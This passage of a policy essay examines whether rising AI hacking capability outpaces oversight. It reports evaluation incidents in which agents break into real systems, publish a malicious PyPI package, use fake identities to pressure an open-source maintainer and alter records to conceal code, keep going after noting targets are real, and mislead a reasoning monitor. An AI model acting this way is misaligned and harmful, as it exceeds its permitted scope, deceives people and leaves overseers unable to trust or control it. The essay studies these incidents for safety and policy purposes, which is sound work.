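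A company's rating of its own product deserves some suspicion, since a frightening result also advertises how capable the product is. Irregular, a company that tests models for developers, was more reserved. Its *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reports that the model consistently found and exploited serious flaws across a range of targets, but did not succeed against fully hardened ones. The two assessments may be compatible, because "hardened" has no standard meaning and the companies chose different targets. Irregular's most useful finding for defenders is that GPT-6 Astra scored about the same as GPT-5.6 Sol on exercises in avoiding detection (52% and 51%), even though Astra was clearly better at finding and exploiting flaws. If this pattern holds, a network with people watching it is in a much better position than Zero Energy was.

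### Mythos Preview and Project Glasswing

Anthropic withheld Claude Mythos Preview from the public in April because the model had found thousands of flaws in operating systems and web browsers. One of Anthropic's examples was a flaw that had gone unnoticed for 27 years in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security. Westword reports that Anthropic gave access to about 50 companies and organisations that manage critical infrastructure, under a programme called Project Glasswing, so that they could fix the flaws the model found. The White House objected when Anthropic tried to extend access to more organisations.

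A restricted release gives defenders a head start, and its value depends on how long others take to catch up. AISI tested two open-weight models, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, and found that they performed about as well on cyber tasks as closed frontier models released four to seven months earlier. For most of 2025, the delay had been six to ten months. With a delay of four to seven months, an open-weight equivalent of Mythos Preview would have been due between August and November 2026. The working attacks that GLM-5.3 built against Firefox are consistent with this estimate but don't prove it, because the test conditions differ.

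Attackers are already using AI models. A group that Anthropic suspected the Chinese government of sponsoring used Claude in an espionage campaign against roughly 30 targets, and got into a small number of them before Anthropic banned its accounts. In late November 2026, an attack on Britain's Department for Work and Pensions, which pays state benefits, left millions of people unable to use many of its online services for five days. TRT Haber's *OpenAI'ın yeni yapay zeka modeli* calls the attack AI-assisted, but adds that the government had not said who was behind it. "AI-assisted" can mean anything from an AI-written email to a fully autonomous intrusion, so the attack is better evidence of how an outage affects the public than of what AI contributed.

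### Writing code that thousands of organisations run

Most software is built largely from other software. A developer who needs to compress files or connect to a database uses an existing open-source package, whose code anyone can read and propose changes to. Maintainers, who are often volunteers, decide which changes to accept. Other developers' systems may then fetch the new version automatically, so one accepted change can run on machines whose owners have never heard of the project.

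One bad contribution can produce many victims this way. In 2020, Russian intelligence corrupted an update to network management software from the American company SolarWinds, and about 18,000 customers installed it. The attackers followed up at only about 100 companies and nine US government agencies. They had reason to be selective because they were after secrets, but extending control inside each victim's network also took skilled people time. The simulated network attacks test that same work. With enough capable AI agents, an attacker might be able to exploit far more of the 18,000 at once.

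A coding model can also do harm by mistake. Many programmers use the same few models, so a kind of error that one model tends to make could appear in a lot of unrelated software. Ordinary testing and review catch many such errors, but there is much more code to check.

AISI studied whether a model would deliberately corrupt shared software without being asked. In *Evaluating Whether GPT-6 Astra Performs Unsanctioned Supply-Chain Attacks*, Souly, Fronsdal and colleagues (2026) put models into simulated hacking challenges in which earlier attempts had failed and internet access seemed to be on by accident. The instructions listed the machines in scope, which did not include the public internet. Other AI models simulated the outside world, so the tested model's actions could not reach real people. The researchers counted how often the tested model attacked an open-source project outside the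 challenge.

According to Help Net Security's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to* (2026), the pre-release version of GPT-6 Astra tried to deliver malicious code in 29.2% of its runs. GPT-5.6 Sol did so in 6.3% of its runs, and GPT-5.5 never did. These figures include runs in which the simulated maintainer blocked the attempt. Some runs hit their length limit, so longer ones might have produced more attempts.

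The percentages don't predict how often this would happen in ordinary use. AISI designed the scenarios to bring out the behaviour and switched off the classifiers that OpenAI uses to block it. Souly and colleagues also think the model may have carried out some of the attacks because it detected signs of a simulation. The comparison between models is more informative because they all faced the same kind of test, but it could still be misleading if newer models are better at spotting simulations.

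Clearer instructions helped a great deal. When AISI added a line to the ten scenarios that had produced the most attacks, stating that anything not listed as in scope was out of scope, runs with unsanctioned actions against outside targets fell from 26 of 50 to 4 of 49. In the same ten scenarios, GPT-6 Astra requested permission for a specific action in 82% of runs. The older models never did. The automated reply always told it to continue using its best judgement, and in 44% of runs it treated that reply as permission. A real person answering would presumably have stopped many of the attacks, but developers build agents to work unattended, so often nobody is there to answer.

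### Passing as a person

The scenarios in that study were based partly on AISI's own July 2026 tests, in which agents used their internet access to act against real people. AISI's *Incident Report*, published in August, describes 19 actions beyond the limits of the test, in 10 of 122 runs. Claude Mythos 5 took 17 of them and GPT-5.6 Sol took two. In the most serious case, an agent running on Mythos 5 tried to add malicious code to a real open-source project. It researched the project's maintainers, created several fake identities and used them to press one maintainer to approve the code. When someone publicly challenged the code, the agent edited its earlier activity to make it look harmless.

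The maintainer refused the code, and AISI found no evidence of real-world harm. But AISI admits that in several cases harm was narrowly avoided, and that this depended on an alert person rather than any technical barrier.

The software developer Simon Willison thought the agents' behaviour was "entirely unsurprising", because AISI had given them open internet access and disabled the developers' filters. AISI accepts much of this. It had not told the agents to avoid deceiving people, and errors in some of the instructions made the challenge appear impossible without going outside its scope. But agents also went outside the scope in some runs where they had everything they needed to solve the challenge properly. Confusion about what was real doesn't explain all of the behaviour either. Transformer's *What the latest rogue AI incidents should teach us* points out that one agent carried on after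 noting that it was on "real GitHub", the website that hosts the project. AISI later questioned several models about whether such a target was real. Its *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (2026) reports that Mythos 5 gave invalid justifications more often than any other model questioned.

Willison's objection concerns why the agent tried to deceive people. Its ability to do so matters more for judging the danger of impersonation, since a criminal could order an agent to do the same thing. The incident is mixed evidence of that ability, because the agent kept up a deception involving several identities without human help but failed to fool a maintainer who was paying attention.

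Developers can also train a model to be more persuasive, as AISI found in a large study of conversational AI published in *Science* in December 2025. Talking a wary engineer into running unknown code takes rather different skills, but many scams and intrusions begin with an unsuspecting person.

Official figures for AI-assisted fraud are still fairly low. In 2025, the FBI's Internet Crime Complaint Center recorded about 22,000 complaints with a reported link to AI. These accounted for roughly $900 million of the nearly $21 billion in losses from all internet crime. The true figure could be much higher, because victims who never realised that a voice was synthetic would not report it as such. Individual losses can be large. The engineering firm Arup lost about $25 million in 2024 after an employee in Hong Kong joined a video call on which the apparent colleagues were all fakes. Even so, it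 would take 40 frauds of that size to reach $1 billion, and the FBI's total for AI-linked losses in all of 2025 was just short of that amount.

Impersonation by itself therefore seems unlikely to cause a catastrophe in a single incident, though there may be exceptions. In 2013, hackers took over the Associated Press's Twitter account and posted a false report of explosions at the White House, and American shares briefly lost about $136 billion. They recovered within minutes, and such a fall would not meet California's definition anyway. In the Harvard Gazette, the Harvard computer scientist James Mickens mentioned tampering with financial systems to move the stock market as one of his worries. More often, impersonation is dangerous because it gets an attacker past the people who control access to something more valuable, such as a password, a payment system or the code of a popular package.

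### How the abilities combine

People have already combined all of these abilities. In 2024, someone using the name Jia Tan hid a backdoor in XZ Utils, a compression tool included in most versions of the Linux operating system. Jia Tan had made useful contributions for more than two years, while other, probably fake, accounts pressed the overworked maintainer to share control. Andres Freund, an engineer at Microsoft, found the hidden code after he noticed that logins were taking about half a second longer than they should. By then it had reached only some early releases of Linux, mostly for testing. If he had found it a few weeks later, it might already have been on a very large number of servers.

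An AI version of this attack would use fake identities to get malicious code accepted, spread it through shared software, and exploit security flaws to take over each victim's network. Agents have attempted or completed each of these parts separately, but no public test has shown a model doing all of them against defended targets. AI could write the code and messages for a hundred projects at once, but earning a maintainer's trust takes months, and more computing power doesn't shorten that.

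An attack that usually fails can still be likely to succeed at least once if it is repeated enough times. Suppose an attack has five stages and an agent has an even chance of getting through each one. A single attempt would succeed about 3% of the time, but a hundred independent attempts would have a roughly 96% chance of at least one success, and each may cost only a few hundred dollars. Real attempts aren't independent, though. Once a maintainer reports a suspicious contribution or a security company identifies the malicious code, other targets know what to look for, and later attempts become much less likely to work. Attackers therefore gain most from repeated attempts when defenders are slow to share what they learn.

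None of this requires an AI that has turned against people. In *AI Doesn't Have to Go Rogue to Break the World*, the security expert Schneier (2026) distinguishes between people who use AI to hack and AI systems that hack on their own, "not even maliciously". He thinks the second is worse because people might not notice it. He explains that it can happen because people never state a goal completely. Someone who asks a colleague for coffee doesn't have to say not to snatch a cup from a stranger, because the colleague understands the context. An AI system may not, and may reach its goal in a way that nobody thought to forbid. Schneier adds that the trend doesn't depend on any major breakthrough in AI.

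AISI's incident fits this account well. The agent had an ordinary task, to solve a hacking challenge, and deceiving a stranger was one way to do it. The July break-in at Hugging Face also began during a test. Schneier extends the idea to tax codes, financial regulations and politics, where an AI might find and exploit loopholes. That seems plausible, but it is harder to connect to catastrophic damage as the laws define it, because exploiting a loophole is often legal and the harm tends to build up slowly.

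### The balance between attack and defence

Defenders mainly argue that they can use the same models. A software company has its product's source code and can search it for flaws before release without having to hide. Mozilla, which makes Firefox, credited Mythos Preview with finding 271 of the flaws it fixed in one release in April 2026. When a company fixes a flaw before an attacker finds it, everyone who installs the update is protected from that flaw. If software contains a limited number of serious flaws that models can find, defenders who search first might eventually gain an advantage over attackers.

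Once a flaw is found, however, someone still has to write, test and release a repair, and then every user has to install it. Attackers can also learn from a published repair where the flaw was, so anyone who delays installing it is in more danger than before. Models shorten the time attackers need to exploit a newly revealed flaw, while a hospital may still have to wait for a quiet night to restart its machines. The NCSC now advises organisations to deal with flaws within hours rather than days, and to disconnect old systems that they cannot update or monitor. Haigh accepts that none of this advice is new. Many organisations have failed to follow it for years, and a hurried repair can itself crash a system.

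Attackers still have to avoid detection. In AISI's incident, general security monitoring flagged unusual traffic and staff shut down the tests within about an hour, but the unsanctioned activity had begun three days earlier. Transformer notes that detection took at least several days in all of the summer's cases, and weeks or months in some. Three days is a long time for an AI agent. GPT-6.2 Astra's median run on Zero Energy took about 15 hours, although it might have had to work more slowly to evade a team that was looking for it.

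Safeguards also make attacks harder, at least for people using a company's own service. AISI compared two models released six months apart and found that experts needed 40 times as much effort to get past the newer model's safeguards for certain malicious requests. It also found weaknesses in every system it tested. Safeguards can stop most casual criminals, but a government with a skilled team can put in the extra effort. They also don't prevent misuse of open-weight models once users have removed them.

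Causing physical damage through a cyberattack is harder than stealing data. In December 2015, Russian hackers cut off power to about 225,000 customers in Ukraine after months of preparation. Engineers restored it within hours, largely by sending people to the substations to switch the equipment by hand. Industrial systems also differ from site to site, so an attack that works on one may not work on the next, and many have mechanical protections that software cannot override. AISI's Cooling Tower tests models on a simulated industrial system. The first version of Mythos Preview failed because it got stuck in the office computers before reaching the industrial equipment, so the failure revealed little about its skill with that equipment. A newer version succeeded in 3 of 10 attempts. This suggests that models can attack at least some industrial systems, though the simulation has no staff who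 could intervene by hand.

A cyberattack can kill people without affecting industrial equipment, for example by shutting down hospitals' computers so that doctors can't see test results and records. Such deaths are scattered and hard to attribute to the attack, and no past cyberattack has clearly killed more than 50 people. Attacks through shared software have already caused more than $1 billion in damage. On present evidence, AI is therefore considerably more likely to contribute to catastrophic financial losses than to mass deaths, at least through cyberattacks.

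## The argument that rising capability raises the stakes of weak oversight

An AI system that could do billions of dollars of damage is not much of a problem if somebody reliably stops it in time. The case for restraining developers from outside therefore depends on comparing how fast AI systems become more capable with how fast people get better at overseeing them. Set out in full, the argument has five premises:

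1. AI systems are becoming more capable.
2. A more capable system can do more damage when oversight fails.
3. Oversight fails at some rate.
4. That rate is not falling fast enough to compensate for the growth in capability and use.
5. Developers do not bear the full cost of the damage.

The conclusion is that society cannot leave restraint to the developers. The argument does not depend on AI systems having hostile aims or on oversight getting worse. Damage can grow even while oversight improves every year, if capability and use grow faster.

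### From predictions to incidents

Markus Anderljung and colleagues, some of whom worked at OpenAI and Google DeepMind, made an influential version of the argument in *Frontier AI Regulation* (2023). The paper argues that dangerous abilities can appear unexpectedly, that developers struggle to keep a released model from causing harm, and that such abilities spread quickly once someone has built them. It describes self-regulation as a useful start but not enough, and calls for governments to set and enforce standards. *Managing extreme AI risks amid rapid progress* (*Science*, 2024), by Yoshua Bengio and colleagues, puts more weight on safety work lagging behind AI development. It estimates that only 1 to 3% of AI publications concern safety, while companies are racing to build systems that act on their own.

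Both papers argued largely from abilities that AI systems did not yet have, while the 2026 version of the argument can be supported with events. In an essay from June, Amodei treated Claude Mythos Preview as proof that AI models had become tools of national strategic importance, and thought that biological risks might soon follow the cyber ones. By September he no longer considered investment in safety sufficient, and wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) that companies must also slow the growth of capability so that risk prevention has time to keep up. His reasons were that AI had been advancing much faster since about the summer and that OpenAI's agents had broken into Hugging Face. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), published in November, he added that the size of the risk depends partly on whether developers are "willing (or required)" to hold back a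 model when something looks wrong. The five premises are meant to show why developers should be required to do so.

### The arithmetic

A simple formula connects the premises:

expected yearly damage = N × q × D

N is the number of agent runs in a year, q is the share of runs in which the agent commits a harmful act that nobody stops, and D is the average damage from such an act. "Expected" damage is an average over many possible years, so damage in any one year may be far higher or lower.

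Suppose that people run agents 10 million times a year, that one run in a million leads to a harmful act that nobody stops, and that each such act costs $100,000. The expected damage is then $1 million a year, from ten harmful acts. If the number of runs grows eightfold and the damage per act doubles, there are 80 harmful acts at $200,000 each, or $16 million. To bring the damage back to $1 million, the failure rate has to fall sixteenfold, to one run in 16 million. If the growth takes a year, the failure rate has to halve every three months.

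A sixteenfold fall in q is less hopeless than it sounds, because q is the rate at which agents attempt something harmful multiplied by the share of attempts that every safeguard misses. Developers could achieve it by cutting each factor to a quarter of its current level. Raising the share of attempts that safeguards catch from 90% to about 99.4% would also be enough on its own.

The formula also leaves out large differences between kinds of use. A run that tidies a spreadsheet and a run that administers a hospital's servers both add one to N, but their chances of doing serious harm are very different. A more careful calculation would multiply the three numbers separately for each kind of use and add the results. If most of the growth in N comes from spreadsheet tasks, total damage will grow much more slowly than N.

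D is the hardest of the three numbers to estimate, because a few very large losses can determine the average. If 999 harmful acts cost $10,000 each and one costs $1 billion, the average is about $1.01 million, and the single disaster accounts for 99% of the total. Someone who saw a random half of these acts would have an even chance of missing the disaster, and would then estimate D at $10,000, about a hundred times too low. A safeguard that prevented all 999 small acts would barely reduce the expected damage.

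Statisticians often describe losses of this kind with a power law, in which the chance of a loss larger than x is proportional to 1/x^α. Extreme losses are more common when the exponent α is smaller. When α is 1.1, the average loss is 11 times the smallest one, and the largest 1% of losses make up about two-thirds of the total. When α is 1.05, the average is 21 times the smallest, so an error of 0.05 in the exponent can nearly double D. When α is 1 or below, the formula gives no finite average, and in practice D depends on how bad the worst possible event is.

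Researchers disagree about how cyber losses are distributed. Thomas Maillart and Didier Sornette estimated in 2010 that the number of identities lost in each data breach followed a power law with an exponent of about 0.7. Benjamin Edwards and colleagues later fitted breach data with a curve that still has many large losses but always has a finite average. Under either curve, a year without large losses is weak evidence that D is small.

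### What Anthropic found in its own tests

Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) is one of the few public attempts to count cases in which AI models broke into real systems. Anthropic began searching its records on 23 July 2026, two days after OpenAI disclosed that its models had broken into Hugging Face, and published the results a week later. Among 141,006 test runs in which Claude could have obtained internet access, the company found six, or about one in 23,500, in which a model had broken into other organisations' real systems. The six runs belonged to three incidents.

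All six runs were capture-the-flag exercises like those AISI uses, in which a model hunts for hidden data. According to the instructions, the environment was a simulation without internet access, but the connection was open because of a misunderstanding between Anthropic and Irregular, the company that built the exercises. The instructions also set no limits on where the model could look.

In one exercise, the fictional target company had the same name as a real website. Claude Opus 4.7 had trouble reaching the simulated target, found the real company online and attacked it in four separate runs. It obtained passwords and access to a database with several hundred rows of the company's data. In all four runs it eventually recognised in its written reasoning that the system was real, but it never stopped for that reason.

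Claude Mythos 5 found a document in its exercise that told new employees to install a software package that did not exist. It decided to publish a malicious package under that name on PyPI, the public registry for Python software. It needed an email address to open an account, so it first tried to get a phone number to sign up for one, and tried to find money, including cryptocurrency, to pay for the number. When that failed, it found a free email provider that PyPI had not blocked. The package was available for about an hour, and 15 real systems ran it. One belonged to a security company that automatically installs new packages to check them for malware. Mythos 5 used credentials from that machine to get into the company's database.

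In the remaining incident, an unreleased research model scanned about 9,000 targets on the internet and used well-known techniques to break into one company's application. It later concluded that the machine was real and unconnected to the exercise, and it stopped.

Anthropic at first called these cases closer to an operational failure than an alignment failure, because the models had been wrong about where they were. It has since withdrawn much of that explanation, saying in a longer assessment that it should not have made such strong claims about what Claude believed based on what Claude wrote. Its researchers re-ran Mythos 5 from points partway through the incident, after editing the evidence. Making it clearer that the environment was real did not meaningfully change the model's actions, and it stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. The researchers also showed individual pieces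 of evidence to fresh copies of Mythos 5, which were much more likely to interpret them as signs of a real system. Anthropic now describes the fault as recklessness and biased reasoning, meaning that the model interpreted evidence in ways that justified continuing.

In August, Anthropic also found a fourth incident, in a set of transcripts (written records of what a model did) that the July search had missed. In January, an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 had broken into outside systems after it was unable to abort its task. This incident brought the total to seven runs. The company then searched about 481 million transcripts, including many from training and from tests unrelated to hacking, and found no other incidents as serious.

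A failure rate depends heavily on which runs are counted in the denominator. Seven runs in 481 million transcripts is one in about 69 million, nearly 3,000 times lower than July's rate. But Anthropic also built a simulated exercise that, much like the real incidents, had open internet access and no solution within its permitted limits, and Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action in roughly 80% of those runs. The number of cases is also small. Even if all six of July's runs had been independent, chance alone would leave the true rate anywhere between about 16 and 93 per million, and the uncertainty is wider because four of them attacked the same company in the same exercise.

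The rate of 43 break-ins per million runs does not show how often Claude would break in during public use. Anthropic had instructed these models to carry out an attack, left off the filters it applies to its released products, and unknowingly given them a way out. The runs lasted between about 10 and 34 hours. Few customers create such conditions, and Anthropic thinks the same behaviour is unlikely in ordinary use. However, the tests did not measure how often customers deliberately try to cause harm, which could make the public rate higher.

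### Does capability turn into damage?

The hacking tests leave little doubt that capability is rising in that field, but greater capability does not necessarily mean greater effect. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor of Princeton University make the best-known case for this in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025). They distinguish between progress in AI methods, the development of useful products, and adoption, which requires organisations to change how they work. Factories took decades to gain the full benefit of electric motors because owners first had to redesign buildings and jobs around them. Narayanan and Kapoor expect AI to spread slowly too, especially where mistakes are dangerous and organisations insist on reliability. In the formula, N may grow quickly for harmless tasks but slowly for those where D is large. They also argue that a system's capability matters less than the power people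 give it, and that society will have time to adapt.

The argument that slow adoption limits the danger is persuasive for an AI system that might one day run a power station, but less persuasive for attacks on one. A criminal doesn't need a procurement committee or a regulator's approval to start using a new model, and the break-ins of 2026 began inside developers' own tests, before anyone had adopted the models. Slow adoption can even increase the danger, because a hospital that takes years to introduce AI is also slow to introduce AI defences. On cybersecurity, Narayanan and Kapoor argue that defenders have long used automated tools to find flaws before attackers do, but this helps only organisations that install repairs promptly.

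Another objection is that even when AI contributes to harm, it may add little to what would have happened anyway. Kapoor, Rishi Bommasani and colleagues argued in 2024 that research on open-weight models too often measured their total risk instead of their marginal risk. If a criminal would have carried out the same theft with ordinary software, the model has added nothing to D. Anthropic's incidents seem to support this view, since the models relied largely on weak passwords and other basic security weaknesses that a competent human could have exploited.

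The objection works well for misuse, where a person already wants to do harm and the model replaces some other tool, but it is much weaker when an agent acts without instructions. Nobody had been planning to attack the security company whose scanner installed the Mythos 5 package. Unless someone else would have found the same weakness, none of the harm would have happened without the agent, even if the techniques were simple.

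Marginal risk also depends on what a new model is compared with. If each model adds 10% to the danger over the last one, every release looks minor, but after ten releases the danger is about 2.6 times what it was. Comparing a new model with rivals already on sale would hide most of that increase, while comparing it with what people could do before any of these models existed would show all of it. The comparison with rivals may still be the right one for a developer deciding whether a single release will change anything.

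### Forecasts of the damage

Amodei made an unusually specific forecast in his September essay, quoted in Tom's Guide's *Anthropic CEO just issued his biggest AI warning yet*. He concedes that the Hugging Face break-in hurt nobody and did minimal economic damage. But he worries that within 6 to 12 months a similar swarm of agents could be capable of "taking over the entire internet with a persistent botnet", potentially doing hundreds of billions of dollars of damage. A botnet is a network of hijacked machines that an attacker controls together. The forecast is only about what a swarm could do, and its period runs from March to September 2027. In effect, he combines the failure rate of summer 2026 with a much larger D.

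*Anthropic's CEO thinks AI agents could hack the internet* (Sabin, 2026) collects reactions from security specialists, who disagreed about the CEO's claim within days. Rahul Madduluri of the security company Doppel thought persistent swarms of AI agents could already do many billions of dollars of damage, because they would only need to compromise a few widely used software providers. Researchers at another company, Calif, had used AI models to help build a worm, a program that spreads by itself, which could take over accounts on the messaging service WeChat without the victims clicking on anything.

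Numa Dhamani of iVerify considered taking over the whole internet nearly impossible because it consists of many separate networks running different technology. Greg Notch of Expel called the idea far-fetched and complained that Amodei had not shown how it would happen. Rob T. Lee of the SANS Institute pointed out that an ordinary botnet runs almost free on its victims' machines, while an AI swarm needs models and a lot of computing power. A company can cut off attackers who use its commercial model, and attackers who use an open-weight model have to pay for the computing themselves. Lee's point is a good reason to doubt that a swarm could persist for months, but one that corrupted a single popular program might finish before anyone cut it off.

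The claim about "the entire internet" is therefore the weakest part of the forecast, and the argument doesn't depend on it. NotPetya did more than $10 billion of damage while controlling at most a tiny part of the internet.

According to Rai, in *Dario Amodei to Sam Altman*, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind said at a summit in Dublin in October that current systems cannot yet do damage on the scale that may become possible in the coming years. He called the incidents of 2026 early warning shots, and thought that major incidents could come as early as 2027 if companies and governments did not strengthen their security. Amodei does not claim that the models of September 2026 could do such damage either, so the two men differ less than the headlines suggest.

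Past warnings of technological disaster are a reason to doubt this argument. In 2012 Leon Panetta, then the US defence secretary, warned of a "cyber Pearl Harbor", but the United States has had no cyberattack on that scale. In 2019 OpenAI at first withheld the full version of its language model GPT-2 for fear of misuse, then released it nine months later after seeing no strong evidence of misuse. These warnings may still have been reasonable, because a warning can lead people to take precautions. But the cases suggest giving less weight to forecasts of damage than to measurements of ability. Some forecasts of ability have been too low, as when AISI wrongly predicted that no model released in 2026 would break into its hardest simulated network.

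*Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) reports the judgments of 272 experts from 37 countries. Researchers at MIT and the University of Queensland surveyed them between September and November 2025 using the Delphi method, in which experts answer anonymously, read one another's answers and reasons, and may then revise their own. Of these experts, 214 completed all three rounds. For each risk they knew about, out of 24, the experts divided 100 percentage points among five levels of harm it might cause over the next five years, from negligible to catastrophic. Catastrophic harm meant, for example, more than a million deaths or more than $100 billion in financial loss. They did this once assuming that companies and governments added no further precautions against AI risks, and once assuming that they took pragmatic, cost-effective ones.

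| Risk | Chance of catastrophe by 2030, no further precautions | With pragmatic precautions |
|---|---|---|
| Dangerous capabilities of AI systems | 21.5% | 12% |
| AI-enabled weapons and cyberattacks | 21.0% | 12% |
| Competition between developers or states | 16.6% | 7% |

The experts gave 18 of the 24 risks at least a 10% chance of catastrophe without further precautions, and all 24 at least a 5% chance even with precautions. There are good reasons to think these figures are too high. If the risks were independent, a 5% chance for each would imply about a 70% chance of at least one catastrophe within five years. Saeri and colleagues warn against combining the figures this way, because catastrophes are likely to be correlated and the survey did not ask for a joint probability. But the result suggests that some experts were expressing worry rather than making a calibrated forecast. Other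 research has found that specialists tend to give extreme outcomes higher probabilities than forecasters with good track records do.

The sample may also over-represent worried experts. Of the 826 people whose invitations the researchers could track, 20% completed the survey, others volunteered, and everybody rated risks in their own speciality. "Pragmatic precautions" could mean a different set of policies to each expert. The threshold is hard to compare across kinds of harm, since it covered damage to democracy and privacy as well as deaths and money. The researchers first set the financial part at $10 billion but raised it after a pilot test, because some of the risks were already causing more than that every year. On the other hand, the survey ended before the incidents of 2026. The comparison between its two columns seems most useful for the argument, because even experts who expected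 precautions to help thought the precautions would cut the risk of catastrophic cyberattacks and weapons by less than half.

### Is oversight improving fast enough?

The least controversial premise is that oversight sometimes fails. Anthropic's first known break-in happened in January, but neither Anthropic nor Irregular noticed until July that exercises were open to the internet, and nobody was watching the runs closely enough to interrupt them. A developer can reply that the failures happened only because it had removed several layers of protection for the test. When Anthropic checked whether those layers would have worked, it found that its new live monitors reliably caught the behaviour and that the filters on Claude Fable 5 would have blocked all three incidents it disclosed in July. The filters that block dangerous actions in its programming tool would have stopped two of the three.

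The miss rates of separate safeguards multiply only if the safeguards fail independently. Three independent safeguards that each miss one harmful act in ten would together miss one in a thousand, but if the same trick defeats all three, they miss one in ten. Anthropic found a small example of such a shared failure when it tested a monitor that reads a model's written reasoning for signs of sabotage or recklessness. The monitor would have missed the Mythos 5 case, which worries the company most. The model had written that it was in a simulation, and the monitor also treated this as true.

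It is harder to settle whether failures are becoming rarer quickly enough. Anthropic's newer models do behave better. Mythos 5 took severely harmful actions in about 80% of runs of the simulated exercise, while Claude Opus 5 and Claude Mythos 5.1 did so in about 30%. That is less than a threefold fall, and in the worked example the rate must fall sixteenfold to keep damage level. The newer models also took these actions only after stating, correctly, that the exercise was simulated, so the result may not carry over to real systems. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, by contrast, attempted far more supply-chain attacks than its predecessors in AISI's tests.

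According to the July disclosure, the newest of the three models was the one that stopped, which had seemed to be another hopeful sign. But when Anthropic re-ran that model from the middle of the incident, it continued the attack in most cases, so it may have stopped only by chance.

The best reason for optimism is that AI can help with oversight. When Anthropic searched 481 million transcripts, an automated scan picked out 9.2 million with signs of internet access, and Claude reviewed those. A person spending one minute on each of the 9.2 million would have needed more than 75 working years. If oversight becomes cheaper at the same rate as the agents do, it can grow along with N, and the number of runs stops being a problem in itself. But the reviewer may share the blind spots of the model it reviews, as the persuaded monitor did, and Anthropic's earlier agentic search, in July, missed transcripts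 that mattered. Anthropic also says that its monitoring becomes harder to improve as models advance.

A company can also reduce its own failure rate without reducing the worldwide rate. Sabin reports that Anthropic saw several malicious users switch to open-weight models after Claude's safeguards hindered them. In the formula, q covers every model that people can run, and the developers who publish the best figures probably don't contribute the most to it.

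This evidence shows that the fall in the failure rate is neither automatic nor steady, and that a developer can be wrong about whether the rate is rising or falling for weeks after a careful review. It doesn't show that the rate is falling too slowly. Nobody has measured N, q and D for the same set of uses over the same period, so the argument's central comparison is still a matter of judgment.

### Who bears the cost

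Developers have strong reasons to avoid a catastrophe, since they would lose customers, staff and political goodwill. Anthropic stopped all its cyber tests on the day it found the first suspicious transcripts. But developers would pay for only part of the losses their models cause, so they have less reason to prevent those losses than the victims do. Suppose a safeguard costs a developer $30 million a year and prevents $200 million of expected damage, of which the developer would have borne $20 million. Society gains $170 million from the safeguard, but the developer loses $10 million. Liability can shift more of the loss to the developer, but only as far as victims can prove their case and the company can pay.

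Much also depends on whether anyone finds out. The two victims that Anthropic reached before it published its July report had not detected the break-ins, so a less scrupulous developer might have kept quiet at little risk to its reputation.

Competition makes the problem worse. Saeri and colleagues describe a collective-action problem in which a developer that slows down to make its models safer bears the competitive disadvantage alone, while everyone benefits. Their experts rated users and the general public as highly or extremely vulnerable to nearly all the risks, and developers as only moderately to highly vulnerable. The experts held the makers of general-purpose models most responsible for dealing with the risks, along with governments, regulators and standards bodies.

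Amodei agrees that a commercial race makes the risks more acute. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, accepts this but uses it to criticize Amodei's own position. Karpf argues that Anthropic is winning the race, has just had two profitable quarters and is preparing to sell shares to the public. Even if Amodei's concern is genuine, his company has a large financial interest in how fast the industry moves and who sets the pace. The five premises support Karpf on this point, because they concern a developer's incentives and would hold even if every chief executive were sincere.

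A government would not necessarily do better than developers at restraining AI. The developer usually knows more about its model than any official does, and an outside body could restrain the wrong thing or act too late. Insurers or large customers might put some of the missing pressure on developers without a new law. Saeri and colleagues also see a danger that developers' and governments' safeguards will weaken together if competition leads companies to push for looser rules and governments give way.

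## What makes a gap in governance meaningful, and what general law already covers

Developers bear only part of the cost of the damage their models could do, but much existing law is meant to make people pay for the harm they cause. If it already does so for AI developers, the lack of a special AI law may hardly matter. If it doesn't, the remedy depends on why it fails, for example because there is no rule against a danger, or because there is a strict rule but no inspectors to enforce it.

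### Six ways for rules to fall short

- There may be no rule at all. In 2000 the ILOVEYOU worm spread by email from the Philippines to millions of computers. Prosecutors there dropped the case against its author because no Philippine law made spreading such a program a crime.
- A rule's wording or threshold may miss the case. Bennett Moses (2007), in *Recurring Dilemmas*, gives the example of American disability law, which protected workers with an existing impairment but probably not those whom an employer rejected over a genetic risk of future illness. Congress passed a separate law on genetic discrimination in 2008.
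- Companies may have a duty to report a problem to an authority that has no power to stop it. Since 2023, companies listed in the United States have had to disclose a serious cyberattack within four business days of judging it material. The rule gives the Securities and Exchange Commission no power to make them repair their networks.
- An authority may have the power but lack information or staff. The US aviation regulator could have refused to approve the Boeing 737 MAX. Boeing admitted in 2021 that two of its employees had misled the agency about the flight-control software involved in two crashes, which killed 346 people.
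- A rule may act only after the harm. The owner of a burnt-down factory can sue the careless electrician, but usually not before the fire.
- A rule may stop at a border. In 2020 the United States charged six Russian military officers over NotPetya and other attacks. Russia does not extradite its citizens, and none of the six has stood trial.

Bennett Moses, an Australian legal scholar, found that the same legal problems recur with technologies as different as railways and in vitro fertilisation. Some new conduct needs its own law. In other cases, it is unclear how existing rules apply, the rules cover too much or too little, or the reason for them has gone. She doubts that careful drafting can prevent these problems, since nobody can write a precise rule for conduct they can't yet imagine. She thinks legal systems cope with new technology through courts, agencies and law reform bodies that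 can revise the rules.

Technology can also weaken a rule without changing its meaning. *Does Technology Require New Law?* (Friedman, 2001) lists changes in the cost of breaking and enforcing rules among the ways technology affects law. Breaking into a company's network is still illegal, but GPT-6.2 Astra did it in AISI's simulation for a median of $168. If many more people can afford to try, police forces with the same budgets will catch a smaller share of them.

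Timing adds a further difficulty. In 1980 the British scholar David Collingridge described what people now call the dilemma of control. At first, people know too little about a technology's harms to justify controlling it, and by the time the harms are apparent, "control has become costly and slow" (quoted in Genus and Stirling, *Collingridge and the dilemma of control*). *Social Control of Technological Risks* explains that control becomes harder because groups with an interest in the technology's survival have grown up around it. The break-ins of 2026 have revealed some of the harms AI agents can cause, while the number of businesses that depend on agents keeps growing. Collingridge recommended keeping several options open and preferring decisions that are easy to correct. A law that lapses after three years unless legislators renew it would fit his advice.

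### Four tests of a meaningful gap

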